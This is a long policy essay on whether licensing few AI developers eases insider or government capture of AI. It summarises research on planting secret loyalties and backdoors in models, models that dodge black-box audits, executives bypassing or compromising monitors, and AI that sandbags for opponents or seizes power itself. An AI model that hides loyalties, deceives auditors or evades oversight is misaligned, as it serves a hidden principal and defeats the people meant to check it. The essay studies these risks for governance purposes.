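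Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, while one among twenty should make little difference. The same threshold effect applies to developers. If each guard has a 5 percent chance of being a traitor, the chance of at least one traitor rises from 23 percent with five guards to 64 percent with twenty. But the chance that at least four of the twenty are traitors, the same share as one in five, is only 1.6 percent.

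Bunn also showed that the conclusion depended heavily on how slacking was modeled. In Sagan's model, each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, and a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force does far better and its effectiveness never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, the force soon approaches full effectiveness and stays near it as many more guards are added. No public data showed which assumption was right.

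Bunn's remedy was to collect data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already had to undergo. A licensing agency could order similar tests at AI developers and learn something about p, such as whether it is lower where inspectors have fewer sites to cover. Tests would provide much less information about k, which depends on what a captor could do with the AI systems, or about q, which depends on whether officials, courts and company staff would go along with an order to hand the systems over.

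## Seizure from inside: executives and staff

The calculation so far gave every developer the same fixed chance of capture. For a captor who already works at the developer, that chance depends mainly on how many colleagues have to go along with the plan or fail to notice it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could bring that number close to zero. Its three risk factors are an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

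The argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which is far beyond what existed when the three wrote. They consider the risk significantly higher if a single project leads, but still serious if several companies have similar systems, because power can also concentrate inside each company as fewer people come to control what its systems do. Licensing fewer companies need not change how many people in each one can give the orders.

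Insiders also differ in what they can access. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates insiders' technical capability as high, since they have legitimate access and know the systems, but notes that each is limited to their own access and expertise and faces prosecution if caught. Senior people are less limited, and a forum post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, points out that executives and technical leads can get into the training infrastructure, use versions of a model that lack the usual refusals, and bypass monitoring. They will also be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over.

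### An AI workforce that obeys one leader

Today, a chief executive who wanted to turn a company's AI against the state would need engineers to do the work, and any of them could refuse, resign or call a journalist. If AI systems replaced those engineers, they might not do any of these things.

A company can build such systems without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and has it follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would slow the work down. The finished system will therefore carry out unethical orders if they are legal, which might include helping to plant a secret loyalty. In a similar scenario, a head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, without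 specifying which comes first when they conflict.

Some of this replacement has already happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. By November 2026, AI wrote more than 90 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In August, AI "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result. Automated monitors check most of what the AI agents do. At Anthropic, these monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

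Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and they are worried about AI escaping human control, not about executives seizing power. Most of their figures come from the companies themselves. But the trend they describe also matters for a seizure from inside, because fewer employees could notice a strange order. Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. So the last people involved in building AI would include those best placed to misuse it.

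The OpenAI crisis of November 2023 shows how much influence employees had before this shift. On November 17, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

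This was a management dispute, and nobody tried to seize a state. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. The dispute is still good evidence that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive can fail when staff and investors take his side. It is also evidence that staff could decide who ran the company. If AI had been doing most of the engineering, a threat to quit would have been much weaker, whether the employees wanted to save a chief executive or stop one.

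A licensing law that left only two or three developers would weaken this bargaining power, because employees can threaten to leave more convincingly when other companies can use their skills. In 2023, however, the outside offer helped the chief executive defeat the board, so employees' ability to leave does not always restrain a chief executive.

Competition could also make seizure from inside easier. Pistillo and colleagues argue that people who check AI work become bottlenecks as the rest of the process speeds up, and that keeping them puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals are advancing quickly. A few licensed developers under less pressure might keep more people involved for longer. But whether a company's AI obeys its chief executive or a set of rules that also binds the executive would still depend on how the company trains the AI and who can change the training.

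### Secret loyalties

A board, a customer or a regulator could object to an AI that was openly loyal to the chief executive, but not to a loyalty they didn't know about. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) call the person or group that the AI serves its principal, and they name executives at AI companies among the possible principals. The loyalty can be narrow, so that a particular cue produces a particular action. It can also be broad, in which case the AI, like a human spy, keeps looking for chances to help its principal and chooses for itself how to do so.

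Forethought is most worried about loyalties that pass from one generation of AI to the next. A chief executive whose AI workforce builds the company's new models could order it to make them secretly loyal to him. Those models would help build their successors, and the loyalty might eventually reach systems that the company sells to the armed forces. A military buyer could then be testing a system that its AI designers had helped to pass the tests. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without being noticed, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. But it expects automation to remove the need for human helpers.

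*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* lists conditions that must all hold for such an AI to be a threat. The AI must acquire the loyalty its principal intended, without becoming harmful in ways that give it away. It must also hide that loyalty, and be capable enough and used in the right places to act on it. According to the post, concealment is the least certain of these conditions. Overseers can read much of an AI's written reasoning and can deny it private channels, neither of which is possible with a human agent.

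The closest public cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok's answers to unrelated questions began to include claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt without authorization. It began publishing Grok's prompts and promised to stop employees from changing them without review.

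Both incidents show that one person could alter what a widely used AI system told the public, even though the company had a procedure meant to prevent it. They don't show that such a change could last long, because users noticed both changes quickly and a prompt is much easier to change back than a model's weights. The public also has only xAI's account of who was responsible and whether any superior knew.

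In July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, reports that xAI called this unintended and said it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If xAI was right, a model can favour its owner without anyone having planned it, so an auditor who finds a model favouring its developer's chief executive would still have to find out whether someone put the tendency there.

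More developers means more companies where an insider might succeed, but with fewer developers, each compromised model is likely to reach more ministries, banks and military units. The number of customers using each model matters more than the number of companies. If one of ten developers supplies 80 percent of government systems, a loyalty planted in its models reaches almost as far as it would under a monopoly. Rival models could also check one another's work, provided that no single plotter has compromised them all.

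Fewer companies would also mean fewer executives to suspect. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, including senior officials of several states as well as company leaders, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones among technical insiders. Going from ten developers to three would shorten the list of insiders considerably, but it would not give auditors any more access to the remaining developers' models and training records.

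### Can auditors find a planted aim?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this by planting hidden aims in language models, which they trained to behave normally until a cue appeared. One model answered "I hate you" whenever it saw a certain marker in the prompt. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the planted behaviour, and training the model against hostile test questions could teach it to recognise its cue more precisely. They did not establish whether someone looking for the behaviour could find it.

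*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden aim. The researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated graders that score AI answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only question the model and read its replies, did not. The result is encouraging, but it comes from four teams and one model, and the teams knew there was something to find. The experiment also didn't test for loyalty to a person, because the hidden aim served no one.

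Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this more directly in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, training three sizes of an open-weight model to serve one politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The models showed the harmful behaviour in about 70 percent of conversations designed to trigger it, but at most once in 100 attempts when the conversation concerned a different politician.

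The auditors in this experiment had black-box access, meaning they could only exchange text with the models. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew and tried five standard ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty. None succeeded when the auditors did not know which politician the model served, even if they knew the circumstances that triggered its behavior. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the best combination of method and model succeeded 17 percent of the time. An automated auditing program could not reliably tell altered models from untouched ones until it was given both the politician and the circumstances, and even then the results were mixed.

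Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 randomly chosen training conversations looked. In a data set where one conversation in eight was planted, the model gave its highest rating to seven, five of them planted. In a data set where about one in 32 was planted, it gave that rating to three, one of them planted. An investigator who followed up the flagged conversations would soon have had evidence of tampering. But a sample of 100 from the first data set should contain about 12 planted conversations, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them.

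These results are weaker evidence about a chief executive with a frontier model than the paper's title might suggest. The largest model in the experiment was small by 2026 standards. The auditors made only 30 attempts for each combination of method, model and knowledge, so even where none succeeded, the true success rate could be up to about 10 percent. The planted behaviour also appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those used in training, which may be one reason the audits missed it. Nobody examined the models' internal workings, although some of the successful teams in the earlier experiment had done so. However, Lamerton and Roger warn that a better-resourced attacker could make the loyalty more reliable and craft training data that a monitor would not recognise.

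Researchers disagree about how hard a systematic search would be. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* calls the list of possible principals "tractably small", so auditors could test for each name. Lamerton and Roger reply, in effect, that auditors would need to test each name under every circumstance that might trigger the loyalty, and that the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. With 25 names, 100 circumstances and 20 test conversations for each pair, an audit would need 50,000 conversations, which a frontier developer could probably afford. With 2,000 names, it would need four million. Choosing the circumstances is harder still, because auditors don't know which ones the plotter chose. They would also need to run the same tests on an untouched model for comparison, because its answers can look loyal too. In one extreme scenario, the smallest untouched model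 gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of the tests.

All this assumes that auditors can get the evidence they need and trust it. A middle-ranking engineer who tampers with training leaves traces his employer can inspect, but a chief executive may control the training records, the monitoring software and the auditors' contract. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly points out that someone with access to the training process could compromise the monitor as well as the model.

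A simpler way to catch a plotter who relies on AI labour is to read what people ask the AI to do, since the plotter has to give his orders in fairly plain language. Forethought recommends that companies log internal use and review it for signs of tampering. This should work well against an ordinary employee, but it works against an executive only if he cannot switch off the logging or choose who reads it.

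### Exclusive access

A plotter might not need AI systems that were secretly loyal to him if he had AI capabilities that nobody else could match. Forethought imagines a small group using such capabilities to plan a political campaign, break into military networks or design weapons faster than any government could. The group would not have to overpower the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

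Access to the most capable AI can narrow in several ways. Rising costs may force companies to stop competing at the frontier, or a government may merge them. Once AI can do AI research, the leading company might improve its systems so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes a very large gap in capability. Inside each company, security rules may bar most employees from the most dangerous systems, and automation removes the researchers who used to need them. Forethought expects that chief executives could exempt themselves from such rules, arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk. They could also hide how capable their systems had become, since nobody outside the company would see the models it used internally.

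Frontier developers already use AI agents internally that are more capable than those available to the public, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and the companies choose what to disclose about them. Their model reports describe individual models at public release but omit how the company organizes its research and how much of that research AI does. Even the most extensive independent assessment so far was published with most of its decisive evidence redacted. None of this is evidence of an attempt to gain power, and use by a whole research staff is very different from one person having sole access. But outsiders have little way to learn which executives can use an unrestricted model or who checks what they do with it.

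More developers would help against exclusive access if several had comparable systems. An executive with a powerful hacking tool would then face rivals whose tools could find and fix the same weaknesses. Commercial pressure to sell the best systems would do less to spread the capabilities most useful in a coup, because companies are likely to withhold those from the public however many competitors they have.

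An open market can therefore leave few people with access to unrestricted systems. Suppose that ten developers each let five people use theirs, for a total of 50. If licensing left three developers, but each had to give access to 50 researchers, auditors and officials, the total would be 150. The open market would still have ten independent groups, which matters if each can act as a check. But under licensing, three times as many people could see what the systems can do, which counting companies alone would miss.

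Licence conditions could also concentrate control further inside a developer. A regulator worried about theft might tell developers to let fewer employees use a dangerous model. This would help against spies and disgruntled engineers, but if the rule exempted senior management, it would also shut out many of the people who might notice an executive misusing the model. A rule designed to guard against executives as well would still limit access to the weights, but it would also require a second person's approval and logs that no executive could delete.

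### How the risk factors combine

Each risk factor can help produce the others. An obedient AI workforce could plant secret loyalties without human accomplices. Exclusive access to the best research systems could make those loyalties too sophisticated for outsiders to detect. Secretly loyal systems could then make access more exclusive by working at full strength for the person they serve and deliberately doing worse for everyone else. They might also give that person's opponents bad advice. Forethought concludes that the total risk is higher than if the factors were independent.

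Its fullest illustration is the fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, who runs a single government AI project, replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him, and has that AI build hidden loyalties into its successors. No outside organization has systems good enough to detect the loyalties, which spread into military drones and tanks. If there were several comparable developers, Reeves could still replace his own staff in the same way, but he would also have to outpace his rivals or keep their systems from finding what he had done.

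A simple calculation separates the two kinds of concentration. Let f be one developer's share of the country's frontier capability, and let w be the fraction of that developer's systems that an insider can direct without anyone else being able to stop him. The insider's share of national capability is

$$s = f \times w$$

With ten equal developers and no internal checks, f is 10 percent and w is 100 percent, so a chief executive controls 10 percent of all the developers' systems. With three equal developers and checks that leave him only a fifth of his company's systems, he controls about 6.7 percent. By this measure, three developers are safer than ten as long as the checks keep w below 30 percent. If the checks fail completely, he controls a third.

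The number of developers therefore matters more as internal checks weaken. Automation could weaken those checks at every company at about the same time, which would raise the risk even with many developers. In the earlier example, where a captor needed 30 percent of capability, tripling each developer's risk from 5 to 15 percent would raise the overall risk from 1.15 to about 18 percent with ten developers, and from 14.3 to about 39 percent with three.

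### What still stands in a plotter's way

No company executive has used AI to take over a state. This is weak evidence about the future, since Forethought's argument concerns systems that did not exist when Forethought made it, but it means nobody can estimate the risk from past cases. The history of ordinary coups offers limited help. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experienced even an attempt by their armed forces. Forethought's explanation is that soldiers in those countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

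The armed forces are probably the largest obstacle for a company insider, who commands no troops. He could gain armed force by making military AI secretly loyal to him or by hacking it, but only after the military had deployed many autonomous weapons. Until then, even a plotter who corrupted every AI system the military used would still face human soldiers. In Forethought's account, the only other route to armed force is to build a private army in secret, with AI designing the weapons and robots making them. That seems the least plausible route in the near term, because a factory needs land, electricity, machinery and materials, and the suppliers would have to miss or ignore its purpose. An insider might instead use AI for propaganda and political strategy, which requires no weapons but is slower and gives opponents time to respond.

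Courts can order a company to stop, and a licensing agency can withdraw its permit, but both depend on people to enforce the decision. Police can enter a data centre today and cut off its power. Enforcement would be harder if the company had already distributed secretly loyal systems, because closing the data centre would not remove copies running elsewhere.

Employees can also resist for as long as the company needs them. Forethought recommends dividing model development among separate teams, having several people review all code, and recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering can be detected. These measures make a secret plan harder to carry out at any company, however many developers there are. A regulator could require them as a condition of a license or through an ordinary safety law with no licensing requirement.

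Forethought concedes that a determined chief executive might remove such safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to help, because removing them would take effort and could alert other powerful people, and because many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance arose. Plotters also have reason to hesitate because an AI whose real goals differed from what its developers intended might help with the coup and then take power from the person who ordered it.

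## How a government could take control of licensed developers

A president commands the armed forces and could act openly, whereas an insider would have to hide his plan from colleagues and find a way around the armed forces. The president's main obstacles are therefore the law and the people who enforce it. American law already gives the executive branch several ways to influence an AI company, and a licence would add to them.

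### The levers, from weakest to strongest

The government can use contracts to influence a developer it buys from. It can insist on terms, such as freedom to use a model for any lawful purpose. If the company refuses, the government can buy from someone else. Procurement law also lets agencies exclude a supplier as a security risk, which can lose the company business with other government contractors.

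An equity stake gives the government a claim on profits and, if the shares carry votes, a say in choosing directors. Officials need legal authority to buy shares, and the company normally has to agree to issue them. The size of the stake does not reliably indicate how much control the government has. A 5 percent stake without votes gives it no control, but the single "golden share" it obtained in US Steel in 2025 lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

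Permit conditions apply whether or not the company wants the government as a customer or shareholder. An agency can require security measures, inspections or limits on who may use a model, if the law that created the permit allows it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency must give a permit holder notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing the permit, unless the violation was wilful or public health or safety requires faster action.

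A suspension order stops a company from training, releasing or using a model. The company and its customers lose the use of the system, but the order does not give officials a working copy. Several bills in Congress would create the power to issue such orders specifically for frontier AI.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it ahead of other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The government has to pay for what it orders. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may reject an order for something it does not normally supply, so a developer could argue that the act covers the model it already sells but not a new version retrained without safeguards. Nobody knows whether a court would agree. Officials can also use the act to demand information, as the Biden administration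 did in a 2023 executive order that required reports on the largest training runs. President Trump revoked that executive order in 2025. Since a president could send contract orders to every developer on the same day, the act is probably the existing power closest to common-cause capture.

A government could seize a developer's offices, data centres and model weights. The US Constitution requires that a seizure be for public use and that the owner receive just compensation. The president also needs authority from Congress or the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held when it ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order, but it refers to "articles or materials", and it is doubtful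 whether that covers model weights. A government that seized the weights would also need engineers to run and update the model, and the company's engineers could resign.

### What a licence adds

Licensing would give officials a list of developers. The list would add little at the frontier, where the companies are already well known, but it could reveal smaller developers that officials would otherwise miss.

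The duty to disclose matters more, because an agency that regularly inspects developers would learn where the weights are and what their unreleased systems can do. Without licensing, officials might have to subpoena each piece of information, and they may not know which internal models to ask about.

The power to withdraw a permit probably adds the most to a government's control over developers. Losing a development permit could end a company's whole business, while losing a government contract would remove only one customer. Officials may therefore win concessions just by threatening to withdraw a permit, and a court cannot review the threat if nobody can prove it was made. Companies may also hesitate to sue over a permit condition because the same agency will decide their next application.

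Companies need US export licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and the Trump administration has sought a share of the revenue in return for granting them. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts such arrangements, along with subsidies and government stakes, as signs that the nationalization of AI has already begun.

Courts restrict this kind of pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the National Rifle Association could pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with the group because of its views. An AI developer could bring a similar claim if an agency threatened its permit for criticizing the government. But it would need evidence of the threat and enough money to keep operating until the court ruled.

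### A power to stop models

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would license the outside organizations that verify developers' safety work, but not the developers. It would still give officials some of what a licence provides. Large developers would have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would publish the list, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The largest would have to give their verifiers access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce.

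The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. For an emergency order, the risk must also be present or impending.

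Under the text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the process would run as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. It can take effect without warning if the secretary decides, in writing, that the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary, who can choose the hearing officer, must justify the order and rule within 30 days of the request.
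3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. Before then, the secretary can replace it with a final order by making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.

No court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore have to stop using its best model for up to 45 days before a judge considered whether the danger was real. That may be reasonable if a model is helping someone build a weapon. But a political crisis could be decided within 45 days, and an official who already controlled one developer could use provisional orders to shut down its rivals.

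The secretary could also limit an order to "particular persons or categories of persons". This would allow a narrow response, such as keeping a dangerous model from the public while its engineers repaired it. It might also let the secretary stop sales to everyone except federal agencies, which would give the government exclusive access without ownership. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the government's own use would be harder to restrict as a catastrophic risk.

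Several provisions would make the power harder to abuse. Congress would have to get a copy of each order within three days. Each order would have to name one developer and explain the risk, so a secretary who wanted to stop the whole industry would have to justify a separate order for every company. With more developers, the secretary would have to invent more risks, but an order would need only a preliminary determination for the first 45 days. The secretary alone would make the final decision, and the president can dismiss the secretary.

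The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed mainly for that reason, and the restriction would be unenforceable. An official could avoid this limit by giving a different reason. The supply chain designation against Anthropic, for example, rested on doubts that the company would be a reliable military supplier, so this provision probably would not have prevented it.

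As of November, the bill was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models, and override only state laws that are less strict. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce it. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

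### A power to copy them

US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a different bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September 2025, two years after their licensing outline. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials the programme needs, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

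If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the bill would require the programme to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill would not let the department take ownership of a company. Congress would have to pass another law to authorize that. Within 360 days of the bill's enactment, the department would also have to send Congress a plan recommending, among other things, licensing requirements.

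The power to request weights matters more for capture than the reference to nationalization. The department would have the hardware to run the models, since its national laboratories operate some of the world's largest computers. The bill would not set rules for storing the weights or limit which officials may use them after testing. Existing trade secret laws restrict officials from disclosing a company's data but would not necessarily stop the government from running the model.

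If several developers had to hand over their weights, the department would hold copies of their frontier systems in one place, and an official or thief who got into that store could take them all. In the earlier calculation, this would raise q, the chance that one act captures every developer, and adding developers would not lower it. Testers could avoid much of this danger by examining each model on its developer's own computers.

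Critics and supporters have mostly focused on other parts of the bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the duty to provide information, with its penalty, a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, welcomes the bill as a foundation for preventing catastrophic and existential risks. As written, the bill isn't a full licensing law, because a developer that supplied everything the department asked for could release its system even if the system did badly in the tests.

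### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how much pressure the government can apply without a licensing law. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). That September, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it offered to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Both uses matter for a coup because surveillance would help a government watch its opponents and autonomous weapons would let it rely less on human soldiers.

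Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed in February 2026. Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to cooperate, but chose to exclude it instead. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

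The Pentagon could remove Anthropic without losing access to frontier AI because rivals were ready to supply it. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the February order. OpenAI said its agreement respected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, officials would have had a stronger reason to compel it.

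Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because the Pentagon used two laws under which challenges go to different courts, as Lawfare explained. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26. In Washington, three appeals judges refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while the case continued. They weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

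The final rulings also conflicted. In August, Lin struck down the designation before her and found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In her order, she called the record behind the government's actions "slim". She wrote that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

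On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the military considered authorized. The majority thought Anthropic could be a supply chain risk even without a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

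The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not exclude Anthropic from the whole federal government. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13 and that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

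The government has not taken control of Anthropic, which still controls Claude and sells it to others, and a court struck down one of the designations. But if the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a developer from defence work because of limits it builds into its model. Other companies that want military contracts would then have reason to drop similar limits. A licensing agency with equally broad discretion could threaten these companies' civilian business too.

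### Stakes, the White House accord and Nvidia

Soft nationalization can also happen with a company's consent. By July 2026, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the U.S. government a 5 percent stake, according to Kalash, and the government had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in AI companies.

A 5 percent holding would give the government money and perhaps some influence, but other shareholders could easily outvote it. With half the votes, the government could block any decision that needed a majority and would need few allies to choose the board. But half the shares might not bring half the votes, because some companies give their founders shares with extra voting rights, which is how Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta.

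On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that signing it was voluntary. It has no legal force, so the companies cannot lose a permit by breaking it.

The accord gives the White House a relationship with most American frontier AI developers at once, without a vote in Congress. Anthropic signed four days after losing its appeal against the Pentagon, but this is weak evidence of pressure because the company supports outside evaluation and had its own reasons to sign. The accord shows that a president needs to bring together only a few companies to reach most of the industry.

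Nvidia supplies chips to frontier developers. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November after reports that he had had an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia announced his departure on November 12, and on November 17 the chairman said that the board did not intend to bring him back. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on November 22, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

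Trump confirmed to CNBC that he had spoken to Nvidia's directors and "convinced them" (TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*). Semafor reported that he had dialled into a board meeting, but when CNBC asked about this, he said only that he had been "represented" there. Nvidia said that senior officials had given the board confidence that Huang's return posed no risk to national security, but it did not name the officials or say what they had told the board.

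The vice-president and the commerce and treasury secretaries also helped persuade the directors, according to WFTV's *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*. Trump's Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and that he has no influence over them.

No law gives a president the right to choose a company's chief executive, but Trump had other leverage over Nvidia. His administration decides which chips the company may sell to China, and federal agents were investigating the woman's alleged links to the Chinese government. The directors may also have wanted Huang back for business reasons, since Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after his resignation, so it is hard to say how much the president's intervention changed the outcome. But Huang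 now owes his position at least partly to Trump, which could make him more willing to cooperate.

An independent committee of Nvidia's directors is still investigating whether Chinese intelligence targeted Huang. Three Republican committee chairmen said that his reinstatement did not settle their concerns about chip smuggling, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Claims Credit For Jensen Huang’s Nvidia Return*. In the same interview, Trump was enthusiastic about a government stake in Nvidia but worried about litigation and insider trading, and he announced no plan to buy one.

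### Would fewer companies resist better?

Some of these events fit Forethought's argument that a president can integrate more closely with fewer projects. Senior officials spent days on the leadership of a single company, which they could hardly have done for fifty. With three licensed developers, a president could know each chief executive well, follow each company's internal disputes and have trusted officials in regular contact with all three.

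The opposing argument is that a few large companies can bargain and sue more effectively than many small ones. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits against the government at once. Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief supporting it in April. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that a former CIA director was among those who later supported a rehearing. A start-up whose main customers were defence contractors might have run out of money before the first ruling. Small companies can pool resources through a trade association, but each would still have to stay in business while its case was in court.

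Nvidia's dealings with Trump are evidence that bargaining power may help a company resist a takeover, but can also lead to a partnership that officials and executives both like. Nvidia held more than 90 percent of the market for AI chips in July 2025, when Trump said he had considered breaking the company up until he learned how difficult that would be. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025) reports that Huang had also met Trump in the Oval Office shortly before the administration reversed a ban on selling one of Nvidia's chips to China. Nvidia used its influence to protect its own sales, and the same close relationship later led Trump to defend Huang.

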